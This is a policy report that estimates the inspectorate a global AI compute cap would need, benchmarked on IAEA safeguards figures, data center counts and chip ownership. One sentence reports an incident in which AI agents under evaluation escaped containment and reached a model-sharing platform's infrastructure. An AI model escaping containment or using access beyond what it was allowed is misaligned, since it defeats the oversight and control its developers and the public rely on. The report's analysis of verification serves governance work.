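# IAEA inspectors, their access rights, and the inspectorate a global AI compute cap would need

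## What has to be estimated, and why the IAEA is the starting point

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the civilian use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors visit power reactors, fuel plants, laboratories and stores. Scholars and public figures, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have looked to it as a model for governing artificial intelligence, as Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*. In one version of the idea, states would agree to cap the computing used to train an AI model, and an international body would send inspectors into data centers, the buildings that house the chips, to check whether states comply.

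No inspectorate for a global AI compute cap exists, and a limited search turned up no published figure for the staff it would need. This report therefore makes its own estimate. It starts from the IAEA because the agency has done comparable work for decades, with a few hundred inspectors for more than 1,400 sites, and because it publishes how much time they spend in the field.

### The IAEA's year

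The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. For most countries they rest on a comprehensive safeguards agreement, modelled on INFCIRC/153, under which a state without nuclear weapons places all its nuclear material under safeguards. Many states have added an Additional Protocol, modelled on INFCIRC/540. It requires a state to declare more and gives inspectors complementary access, which is short-notice entry to places outside routine inspection.

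Saudi Arabia, for example, recently accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, and the inspection text accompanying its planned nuclear deal with the United States allows snap visits only at declared sites, as The Times of Israel reported in *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. Declared sites are facilities that the state itself has reported to the inspecting body.

Safeguards follow a yearly cycle that begins with the state's declaration. The state gives the IAEA the design of each facility, keeps accounts of the nuclear material inside, and reports changes to those accounts as they happen. Roughly once a year the operator takes a physical inventory, and inspectors visit to compare it with the accounts. They count items, weigh some of them, take measurements and samples, and examine the seals and camera recordings left from earlier visits. They also visit the more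 sensitive facilities between inventories.

Analysts at headquarters compare the results with satellite images, trade data and other information about the country. Each year, the IAEA draws a conclusion for each state and reports it to its Board of Governors. The weaker conclusion is that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. The stronger one is that *all* the state's nuclear material did, which the IAEA can conclude only if the state has the Additional Protocol and the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activity.

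Wasil stresses that the IAEA does technical research, inspects, and evaluates evidence, but cannot punish anyone. When it found Iran in violation, it reported the case to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. So the number of inspectors to estimate is the number needed to detect a violation with reasonable confidence. Governments decide whether to act on a finding, however many inspectors there are.

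### What inspectors would check under a compute cap

Training an AI model consists of an enormous number of arithmetic steps. The unit for counting them is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the operations used to train a model, or on the chips that anyone may hold outside monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the threshold in such an agreement as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and notes that negotiators can state it as a total (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP per second). One relation connects the two:

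**operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually reached × seconds**

Someone with few chips therefore needs a very long time to train a large model, so a limit on unmonitored chips also limits training. The usual unit for comparing different kinds of chip is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a processor common in AI data centers.

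The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to check compute, although data and algorithms also matter. Frontier models require it, large installations are easy to detect, states can withhold it because it is physical (anyone can copy an algorithm), it is measurable, and few companies control it. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each dual-use item under the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that controls nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

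The organization verifying a cap, here called the cap body, would have to establish where the chips are and what their owners use them for. Finding and counting chips is close to what the IAEA already does. Chips have serial numbers and sit in racks, so an inspector can check them against a register.

Establishing how chips are used is harder, and the nuclear comparison helps less. A container of uranium under an intact seal has not changed since the last visit, but a cluster of chips can switch from inference (running a finished model for its users) to training a new model without anyone moving hardware. A violation can also be brief. At half its rated speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100s performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the initial ceiling in every draft treaty described below, in about 23 days. An inspector who came once a year could therefore find every chip in place and still have missed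 a prohibited training run.

Machines could do part of the monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data center's gates and fences as highly feasible within two years. It also notes that security cameras inside the buildings are already standard, although foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reports on a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible.

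The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for producing, at scale, chips that attest to their own use range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes inspection by people as currently deployable, but says it takes a lot of labor, scales badly and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The headcount has to measure that labor, and a cap that came into force in the next few years would probably have to rely on a good deal of it.

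### The proposals

Three proposals give the idea most of its shape, and they imply very different inspectorates.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published the earliest of these proposals, a draft treaty for a global compute cap, in November 2023. States would ban AI systems above one threshold of training compute and regulate those above a lower one. They would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware. They would also commit to negotiating a protocol for letting independent evaluators into the country and an international agency for verification. The draft leaves the inspectorate to those later talks and does not specify how many sites the evaluators would visit or how often.

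Belfield's proposal starts with national regulators. Companies would notify their government before the largest training runs, and auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymized usage reports. In time, regulators might inspect the data centers and compare their findings with the reports. An International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor the national regimes, and a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regime. Trial audits and inspections of data centers would come in the last of the agency's five phases.

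This is not strictly a cap, since crossing the threshold brings scrutiny and, perhaps later, a need for approval. It is relevant here because its division of labor affects how many international inspectors are needed. If national inspectors do the daily work and international inspectors check them, the international staff can be small, particularly if Belfield is right that oversight can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. But everyone then has to trust the national inspectors to some degree.

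The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The agreement would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. States would submit a register of their clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and accept continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used. The permitted verification methods include in-person inspectors, cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared workloads. The paper explicitly compares this with the IAEA's system. As with nuclear material, a country could keep the technology as long as inspectors could confirm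 that its use was harmless.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same ceiling and cluster size as the proposal by Scher and colleagues but a different organization. Scher and colleagues put a council of the United States and China in charge and let the two countries verify in parallel. A medium-sized training run could start only after inspectors representing both countries, physically present at the facility, had approved it in writing, so every such run would need at least two people on site. The website's draft gives the work to a single International Superintelligence Agency, and a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond to a report within 30 days. An official could do much of that review at a desk, which would require fewer staff but would probably reassure a rival less.

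Governments have discussed AI in 2026 but have not taken up a cap on compute. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (Biometric Update) lists this among the incidents that made the question of rules urgent before a UN General Assembly meeting on AI set for December 15. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither agreement limits compute, and in a speech on the same trip President Trump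 rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*).

### The formula

The number of inspectors follows from a short calculation:

**inspectors = (sites × visits per site per year × person-days per visit ÷ field days per inspector per year) + inspectors for work at undeclared places**

*Sites* are the data centers that fall under the cap. Their number depends on the threshold negotiators set, and partly on how owners spread their chips across facilities. If there were too many facilities to monitor, both MIRI drafts would let the verifying body require a state to consolidate its chips into fewer.

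*Visits per site* depend on how quickly a violation could happen and how much the cameras and meters can be trusted in between.

*Person-days per visit* measure how much inspector time a visit takes. An inspection person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, so a team of four that stays three days uses twelve person-days.

*Field days per inspector* are the days left in a working year after leave, training, preparation and report writing. The IAEA publishes calendar-days in the field, which include travel and rest as well as inspection, so dividing inspection person-days by calendar-days in the field underestimates the number of inspectors needed.

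As an illustration with round numbers, 200 sites visited four times a year, at ten person-days per visit, would require 8,000 person-days of inspection. If each inspector manages 100 field days of actual inspection a year, that takes 80 inspectors. Errors multiply because the terms do, so if the true values for sites, visits and days per visit are each twice as high, the answer is 640 inspectors.

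Continuous presence, meaning inspectors on site at all hours, changes the result far more. Staffing one post around the clock takes three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 person-days a year. If each inspector works 100 field days a year, that post needs about 11 inspectors, and one post at each of the same 200 sites would need 2,190 inspectors. Whether inspectors visit or stay is therefore likely to matter more than any refinement of the other terms.

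The last term differs from the others because hidden clusters are not on the list of sites, so finding them depends on leads. In Wasil's account of Iran, whistleblowers exposed the secret nuclear program, and inspections followed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects a similar sequence for AI, in which satellite and infrared images, suppliers' documents and news reports would point to suspect buildings for inspectors to visit. It also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which makes hidden ones harder to find.

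Nobody can derive the number of challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites) from the number of declared data centers, but a treaty can limit them. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft allows at most 20 a year in any one country unless the agency's council votes to change the figure. Under that limit, the United States and China together would account for at most 40 a year.

The formula also counts only the people who enter data centers. The technical body that Scher and colleagues describe would monitor chip factories and police research as well, and it would employ lawyers, analysts and administrators.

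## The IAEA's inspectors and how their time is spent

The IAEA's figures can serve as a benchmark only if they all describe the same year. The best year is 2023, because exact totals are available for sites, visits, field days, staff and money.

In 2023 IAEA safeguards covered 1,367 nuclear facilities and "locations outside facilities" (places that use small amounts of nuclear material). Staff made 3,136 in-field verifications and spent 14,302 days in the field. An in-field verification is any safeguards visit, whether an inspection, a check that a facility matches the design the state declared, or complementary access. The Department of Safeguards, which does this work, had 848 staff and a regular budget of €162 million, plus €28 million in voluntary contributions.

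These figures cover one department. The IAEA as a whole, which also works on cancer care, food and reactor safety, had 2,562 staff and a regular budget of €431.59 million in 2024, according to its annual report. Using those totals as the cost of inspection would overstate it by a factor of two and a half to three.

The available totals for the years after 2023 are rounded. The same annual report gives over 3,150 verifications at more than 1,380 sites for 2024. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verifications, citing a video the agency showed at the symposium. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's statement for 2025, gives the same number of verifications and more than 1,400 sites. That is about 2.1 verifications per site, slightly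 below the 2023 level.

### How many of the staff are inspectors

The IAEA's yearly fact sheets do not separate inspectors from other staff. The only dated count is in the agency's *A day in the life of a nuclear safeguards inspector*, which reports around 280 inspectors in 2021. They spent 14,649 days in the field, according to that year's fact sheet. It also lists a staff of 873, so a little under a third of the department were inspectors.

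The number of inspectors for 2023 has to come from an undated IAEA brochure, which describes "a core group of over 275 inspectors". The brochure's other figures (190 states, over 3,000 visits and more than 14,000 field days) all fit 2023. Another IAEA publication gives a figure of about 275 inspectors among around 870 staff. The number seems to have barely changed for several years, and 275 is a reasonable value for 2023.

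The press sometimes gives a higher figure, such as the 350 in the headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. The definitions may differ, since the phrase "core group" suggests that other staff also go into the field at times. With 350 inspectors, the average time in the field would fall from 52 days a year to 41. The agency's own count is the better basis, though somewhat more people may share the fieldwork.

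### From totals to ratios

Five ratios follow from the 2023 totals.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications per site | 3,136 ÷ 1,367 | 2.3 |
| Field days per verification | 14,302 ÷ 3,136 | 4.6 |
| Field days per site | 14,302 ÷ 1,367 | 10.5 |
| Field days per inspector | 14,302 ÷ 275 | 52 |
| Inspectors per site | 275 ÷ 1,367 | 0.20 |

The ratios depend on one another. Multiplying visits per site by days per visit gives days per site, and dividing that by the days one inspector spends in the field gives inspectors per site. In words, the IAEA employs one inspector for every five sites. (The rounded figures in the agency's press releases, such as "over 1,300" sites, give 4.7 days per visit and 10.8 days per site. The exact totals are the ones to use.)

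The agency calculates the 4.6 days by adding up the days that everyone on the team is away, so two inspectors who are each away for 2.3 days produce the same number.

The fourth ratio, 52 days per inspector a year, is the most surprising. It is about half the 100 days of inspection assumed in the previous section's example. At 52 days each, the 8,000 person-days of work in that example would take 154 inspectors instead of 80. Even 52 overstates the time spent inspecting, because it includes days on which inspectors do not inspect.

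The regular budget comes to about €119,000 per site, €11,000 per field day and €590,000 per inspector. Voluntary contributions raise the last figure to about €690,000. These are averages over everything the department does. For each inspector, the budget also pays for about two colleagues outside the core group, including laboratory staff, technicians and analysts, so an inspector's salary is only a small part of the per-inspector figure.

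### What counts as a day in the field

A footnote in the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) defines calendar-days in the field for verification as the days that staff spend on inspections, complementary access and checks of design information, and on "the associated travel and rest periods". The 2023 fact sheet uses almost the same term, so the definition presumably still holds. The IAEA was less precise when it announced the 2023 results to the public. It quoted Massimo Aparo, the head of the Department of Safeguards, as saying that inspectors had spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear facilities and other locations, but by the agency's own definition that total includes travel and rest.

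An inspection person-day, by contrast, requires access to a facility. If two inspectors fly out of Vienna on Monday, inspect a plant from Tuesday to Thursday and fly home on Friday, their trip takes ten calendar-days and yields six inspection person-days, a share of 60%. The public fact sheets do not give the real share, which must vary widely between a plant in Slovakia and one in Argentina. The table below shows what different shares would mean for the 2023 averages.

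| Share of field days with access | Person-days per visit | Person-days per site | Person-days per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 5.2 | 26 |
| 60% | 2.7 | 6.3 | 31 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 8.4 | 42 |

An IAEA inspector probably has 25 to 45 days of actual access a year. This range is an estimate because the shares used to calculate it are assumptions.

An estimate can use either unit, as long as it uses the same one for the work and for the inspector's year. At a share of 60%, dividing person-days of inspection by 52 would understate the number of inspectors by 40%. The last ratio in the first table, inspectors per site, is unaffected because it does not involve days.

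A compute inspectorate could improve on the IAEA's share if its inspectors lived closer to the sites. The IAEA works from Vienna, with regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto, and has to reach facilities all over the world. The pandemic showed how quickly time away can grow without any extra inspection. In 2020 the IAEA recorded 12,767 days in the field and listed another 2,362 days under quarantine in the countries that inspectors visited. In 2021 the quarantine days still numbered 2,136. (It is unclear whether the totals for the field include them.)

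Even counting travel and rest, 52 days is only one-seventh of the year. Much of the remaining time goes into work that makes the visits useful. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), an IAEA report to its member states, mentions that inspectors prepare for and report on each visit and review surveillance camera images, and that the department assesses each state as a whole and plans the next year's activities there. Training also takes time. The department held 78 course sessions in the year to June 2025, and new inspectors begin with a six-month course. A cap body would have similar duties. Its inspectors might spend more of the year in the field if other staff took over the analysis, but it would then need more of those staff.

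### Where the days go

The agency deliberately spends far more than the average of 10.5 field days at some sites and almost none at others. INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, directs it to concentrate on the stages of the nuclear industry that involve material from which a state could readily make weapons, and to minimize its checks on other material.

The agency's 2025 report explains how it does this for states that have an Additional Protocol and the stronger of the two yearly conclusions. A team for each state first lists the "acquisition paths", each a series of steps by which that state could obtain enough material for a bomb. The steps may include diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. The team then estimates how long each path would take and classes it as near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five years)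 or long term (more than five years).

Next the team sets a goal for how likely the agency should be to detect each path. The goal is higher if the path is short, or if it involves highly enriched uranium, plutonium that is not in irradiated fuel (fuel that has been in a reactor), or either of two sensitive processes, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope useful in a bomb, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Finally the team chooses measures to meet the goals and decides how often and how intensively to apply them. It tries to reduce the number of visits by combining several purposes in one inspection and considering which facilities are near each other. Several levels of management review the plan before the head of the department approves it.

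An enrichment plant therefore gets far more inspector time than a laboratory with a small stock of uranium, though the public fact sheets do not show how much more. The full implementation reports break down the effort by state in their appendices, but the agency restricts their distribution. The 2023 average of 10.5 field days per site may be far from the time spent at any one site. For example, if the 100 most sensitive sites took half of all field days that year, they would have averaged about 72 days each, and the other sites fewer than 6.

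In speed, a large data center is closer to the enrichment plant. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the proposed training ceiling in about 23 days (see the previous section), whereas the IAEA's shortest category runs to two years. A data center with few chips, or with chips poorly suited to training, would be closer to the laboratory. An estimate that applies 10.5 days to every data center is therefore likely too low if the cap covers only large sites, but it could be about right, or even too high, if the cap also covers small clusters.

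The effort is just as uneven between countries. In 2023, 100 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures for states with little or no nuclear material. The agency's field days averaged 75 per state across all 190. If those 100 states took up almost none of them, the other 90 averaged nearly 160.

The average is also low because the agency has had decades to build confidence. Once it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can move to "integrated safeguards" and inspect the declared sites less intensively. In 2024, 71 of the 75 states with this conclusion were under integrated safeguards, according to a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. A new inspectorate would start without such a record, so in its first years it would have no comparable reason to inspect less often.

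### The equipment behind the ratios

Inspectors can go months between visits to a site because they leave monitoring equipment there. In 2023 the agency maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, verified 26,000 seals and received data remotely from 165 facilities. Remote transmission saves inspectors the trip to collect the data and lets them know early when a device is failing. According to the agency's 2025 report, its surveillance systems, electronic seals and unattended instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time.

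In June 2025 the department had about 55,600 registered items in use that had cost over €259 million. That is nearly €1 million per inspector, although the total includes laboratory and office equipment. New tools continue to reduce the work. A floating robot now checks used fuel in storage ponds, which shortens the time staff must be present. Image-recognition software sorts through camera footage, and the agency has approved it for seven facilities in Canada.

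The benchmark's largest weakness for a compute cap is probably that the figure of 0.20 inspectors per site depends on cameras, seals and sensors as well as people. If a cap came into force before both sides trusted comparable devices inside data centers, inspectors would have to do by hand what the IAEA's devices do between visits, and the ratio would be too low by an unknown amount.

### The five nuclear-weapon states

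The IAEA's practice is least helpful for the countries that would matter most to a compute cap, the United States and China. Like France, Russia and the United Kingdom, they are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they have voluntary offer agreements instead of comprehensive safeguards agreements. Each state lists eligible facilities, and the IAEA selects some of them and applies safeguards to the nuclear material there. Because these states may lawfully possess nuclear weapons, the agency does not try to establish that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use.

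When choosing a facility, the agency considers whether the selection would fulfil a state's obligations under another agreement and whether it offers useful experience with new methods or equipment, according to the implementation report for 2019. It also considers cost. If one of these states exports nuclear material to a country with comprehensive safeguards, it may be cheaper to check the material before it leaves. In 2021 the United States asked the agency to consider safeguards for plutonium that it plans to bury permanently, and the two sides are still working out the details.

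As a result, the five states together had only 10 selected facilities in 2024, the same as in 2023, by JAEA's count. That is less than 1% of the more than 1,380 sites under safeguards worldwide. The state can also withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA concluded that in 2024 material in the five states' selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the agreements allow. For 2019, the agency specified that there had been no withdrawals in France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, but it did not include China in that statement.

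With so few sites, these states hardly affect the worldwide averages. The ratios mostly describe how the IAEA treats countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, which is the right comparison for a cap that binds everyone. But the benchmark doesn't include intensive, compulsory inspection in the United States or China on the scale a cap would require. An inspectorate with the IAEA's ratio of staff to sites but only voluntary offers in these two countries would miss most of what it was set up to check. Negotiators who cite the IAEA as a precedent need to specify which of its agreements they mean.

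### More material, the same staff

The ratios have changed over time, mostly because the work has grown without an increase in staff. In 2014, the Department of Safeguards had about 850 staff, and some 1,300 sites were under safeguards, with more than 193,500 significant quantities of nuclear material (IAEA, 2015). A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb. By 2023, the number of sites had risen by about 5% and the amount of material by 22%, to 235,939 significant quantities, while the department had 848 staff.

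Field days rose by about 10% in those nine years, and visits rose by about 13% if complementary access is counted in both years. Each day in the field had to cover about 11% more material than in 2014. This is less of a strain than it sounds, because much nuclear material sits in storage, where inspectors can monitor it mostly with seals and cameras.

Comparable budget figures cover a shorter period. The IAEA reported a regular safeguards budget of €142.9 million for 2019, and that budget had grown by 13% by 2023. The increase is not adjusted for inflation, which was high in 2022 and 2023, so the budget may not have grown in real terms. Voluntary contributions rose faster, from €20.2 million to €28 million. The table adds the years in between.

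| Year | Verifications | Field days | Field days per verification | Safeguards staff | Regular budget (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | over 2,700 | about 13,000 | about 4.8 | about 850 | – |
| 2019 | 2,953 | 13,140 | 4.4 | 862 | 142.9 |
| 2020 | 2,856 | 12,767 | 4.5 | 875 | 145 |
| 2021 | 3,042 | 14,649 | 4.8 | 873 | 147 |
| 2022 | 2,975 | 14,066 | 4.7 | 858 | 152 |
| 2023 | 3,136 | 14,302 | 4.6 | 848 | 162 |

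(The figure for visits in 2014 leaves out complementary access, and the staff figure for 2019 includes consultants.)

Days per visit stayed between 4.4 and 4.8 throughout, even during the pandemic, so this is one of the more dependable numbers in the benchmark, at least for an organization that works as the IAEA does. The agency has coped with the extra material partly by monitoring more facilities remotely, up from 140 in 2019 to 165 in 2023. It has also bought more satellite images, up from 1,768 in 2023 to more than 2,800 in 2025 according to Xinhua, while the number of visits fell slightly.

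These ratios reflect what member states are willing to pay as well as how much inspection safeguards require. When the agency revised its method for planning inspections, the overall number of visits hardly changed, which it noted was consistent with the need to stay within the department's existing resources. In almost all states, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell. The IAEA's fundraising document *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists a rising workload and "ongoing budget constraints" among the agency's challenges. The agency explains there that the regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while improvements depend increasingly on other money. It expects that from the late 2020s the cost of replacing its equipment will exceed what states have contributed in the past.

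The IAEA might well inspect more if it had more money, so one inspector for every five sites is closer to a minimum than to a recommended level. That ratio has been workable partly because the task grows slowly. Between 2014 and 2023, the material under safeguards increased by a little over 2% a year, and the number of sites by less than 1%. AI computing capacity has grown many times faster, so a body enforcing a compute cap could not expect to keep the same ratio for long if its staff stayed at the size set in its founding year.

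## Deciding which data centers to count

The IAEA works from states' declarations, but a body enforcing a compute cap would start without a list of sites. It might have to cover a few hundred data centers or more than 20,000, depending on how many chips a site can hold before the cap applies to it. The number of sites is the first term in the formula for how many inspectors the body would need.

The word "site" also needs a definition. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft covers any group of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents if the chips share a location, exchange more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or work together over a network. One NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 chips, exceeds that limit, as do three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, which a university department could own.

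Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses a very different unit. It treats buildings as one data center if they have the same owner or operator and stand near each other, usually less than 10 km apart. By that rule, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a single site, although Epoch's power estimates imply that it has seven or eight buildings. A count of sites can therefore include a server room and a campus as one site each.

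### The available counts

Epoch's database is the best place to start. It covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the electricity used by the computers, excluding cooling. The smallest use less than 50 megawatts. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts and has computing capacity equivalent to 1.475 million H100s.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its list of data centers covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in early November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Epoch finds sites, mostly in the United States, through news reports, permits and satellite images, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

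Epoch AI's database had 13 sites when it opened in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and 86 by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of that increase came from Epoch's researchers finding and checking more sites rather than from new construction.

An estimate of 400 sites worldwide above 10,000 H100-equivalents seems reasonable, though the true number could easily be half or twice that. The estimate assumes about 300 unlisted sites of roughly 40 megawatts each. If the unlisted sites were as large as the known ones, the total would be about 220 (99 ÷ 0.45), or 127 to 330 across the confidence interval. But Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so the unlisted ones are probably smaller and more numerous.

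Epoch AI's older dataset, *GPU clusters*, includes smaller facilities than the data center database that replaced it. It lists over 500 clusters and supercomputers. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), a cluster that opened after 2024 needed at least 1,000 H100-equivalents to be included, while an older one qualified if it had at least 1% of the performance of the largest cluster of its day.

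Those 500 entries represent fewer than 500 existing sites, because the dataset includes planned clusters and gives a cluster a second entry when its performance rises by more than 20%. The dataset also misses most sites. It captured only 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster performance in early 2025, and less than 4% of Google's own AI chips. It is therefore useful mainly as evidence that clusters of around 1,000 chips are common.

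Market researchers use a different category, hyperscale data centers, which are the large facilities of the biggest cloud and internet companies. Synergy Research Group counted 1,297 of them in the third quarter of 2025 (*Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, 2025). Many of them run search engines, online shops, games and office software. Synergy does not say how many contain AI chips.

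There seems to be no reliable public count of all the world's data centers. TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators* reports that the 1,189 hyperscale sites then operating had 44% of total capacity. Colocation facilities, where companies rent space for their machines, had 22%, and companies' own premises had 34%. Company server rooms are mostly much smaller than hyperscale sites, so the 56% of capacity outside hyperscale sites must be spread over many times as many places.

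Nobody has published a count of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution (a few very large values and many small ones) to data on known clusters. They used it to show that monitoring would reach most chips early and most clusters late, but they gave no total number of clusters.

An estimate can start from the number of chips worldwide. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch's January figure of 15 million, which is already out of date. The five largest sites have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, Epoch's 99 sites would hold about 17 million, and if they are 45% of the total, the world has about 38 million. Older chips provide less compute per megawatt, so 30 million is a reasonable round number for late 2026, though it could be off by a factor of two.

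If all 30 million H100-equivalents were in clusters just above the limit of 16, there would be almost 1.9 million clusters. The real number must be far lower, because most chips are in large sites. If one million of these H100-equivalents, about 3%, are in clusters of between 16 and 1,000, with an average of 50, there are 20,000 such clusters. Both the share and the average are guesses, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

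| Set of sites | Newest count | What it covers | Sites without AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data centers | 99 (late 2026) | About 45% of the world's AI compute | None |
| Large GPU clusters | Over 500 entries (dataset retired) | 10–20% of cluster performance in early 2025 | None, though some do other work |
| Hyperscale data centers | 1,297 (Q3 2025) | Large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies | Unknown |
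| All data centers | No reliable count | – | Unknown, probably most |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | No count; perhaps 20,000 | – | None |

All of these numbers will have changed by the time a treaty takes effect. Synergy's count of hyperscale sites has nearly tripled since early 2018, growing about 15% a year, while the number of nuclear sites under safeguards has grown less than 1% a year. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) lists almost 1,500 more large data centers in the pipeline worldwide, including those of smaller companies. However, much of the growth in computing goes into bigger sites, which add less to inspectors' travel than additional sites do. Hyperscale capacity more than quadrupled while the number of sites tripled.

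### Sites without AI chips

Inspectors can probably leave data centers without AI chips out of their routine visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, takes this approach. Owners would report what they have, inspectors would confirm it, and the verifying body would then exclude facilities that could not support a large training run. Excluding sites this way would take inspector time. With 1,297 hyperscale sites and an unknown number of others, even one confirming visit to each would be a large job in the first years.

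An excluded site can also be converted to AI use later. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Meta's Prometheus in Ohio started as a conventional data center in 2017 and turned to AI in early 2025. It is now the fourth-largest AI site in Epoch's database by computing capacity. A register that excluded it as harmless in 2024 and never revisited that decision would have been missing a major AI site two years later.

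Inspectors would spot many such conversions in satellite images, but not all, since modern AI sites need a lot of visible cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. An inspector could not tell from above whether such a building contained any of these chips.

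Tracking chips is more practical than searching buildings for them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking because few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to its destination. They would then list the sites where registered chips end up. Conventional data centers would need only occasional spot checks, perhaps prompted by a jump in electricity use. Registration would cover new chips, but the inspectorate would still have to find the millions already sold.

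### Which countries and companies have the chips

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's cluster dataset and China had 15%, according to *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had very little. For hyperscale data centers of all kinds, Lightwave's *Hyperscaler spending patterns raise data center capacity growth* puts the US share at 55%. AI compute therefore seems more concentrated in the United States than ordinary computing.

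The figure for China is less reliable than the American one. The cluster dataset included only about 2% of the NVIDIA chips designed for sale in China. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only 3 of the 86 sites Epoch covered in September 2026 were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the known Chinese sites. Epoch estimates its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, enough to fill one to ten sites of that size. Any figure for China's clusters is largely guesswork until China declares them.

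Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 58% of all hyperscale capacity. This supports Belfield's idea that oversight can focus on a handful of companies, since the compliance departments of five companies could supply registers for most of the world's AI chips.

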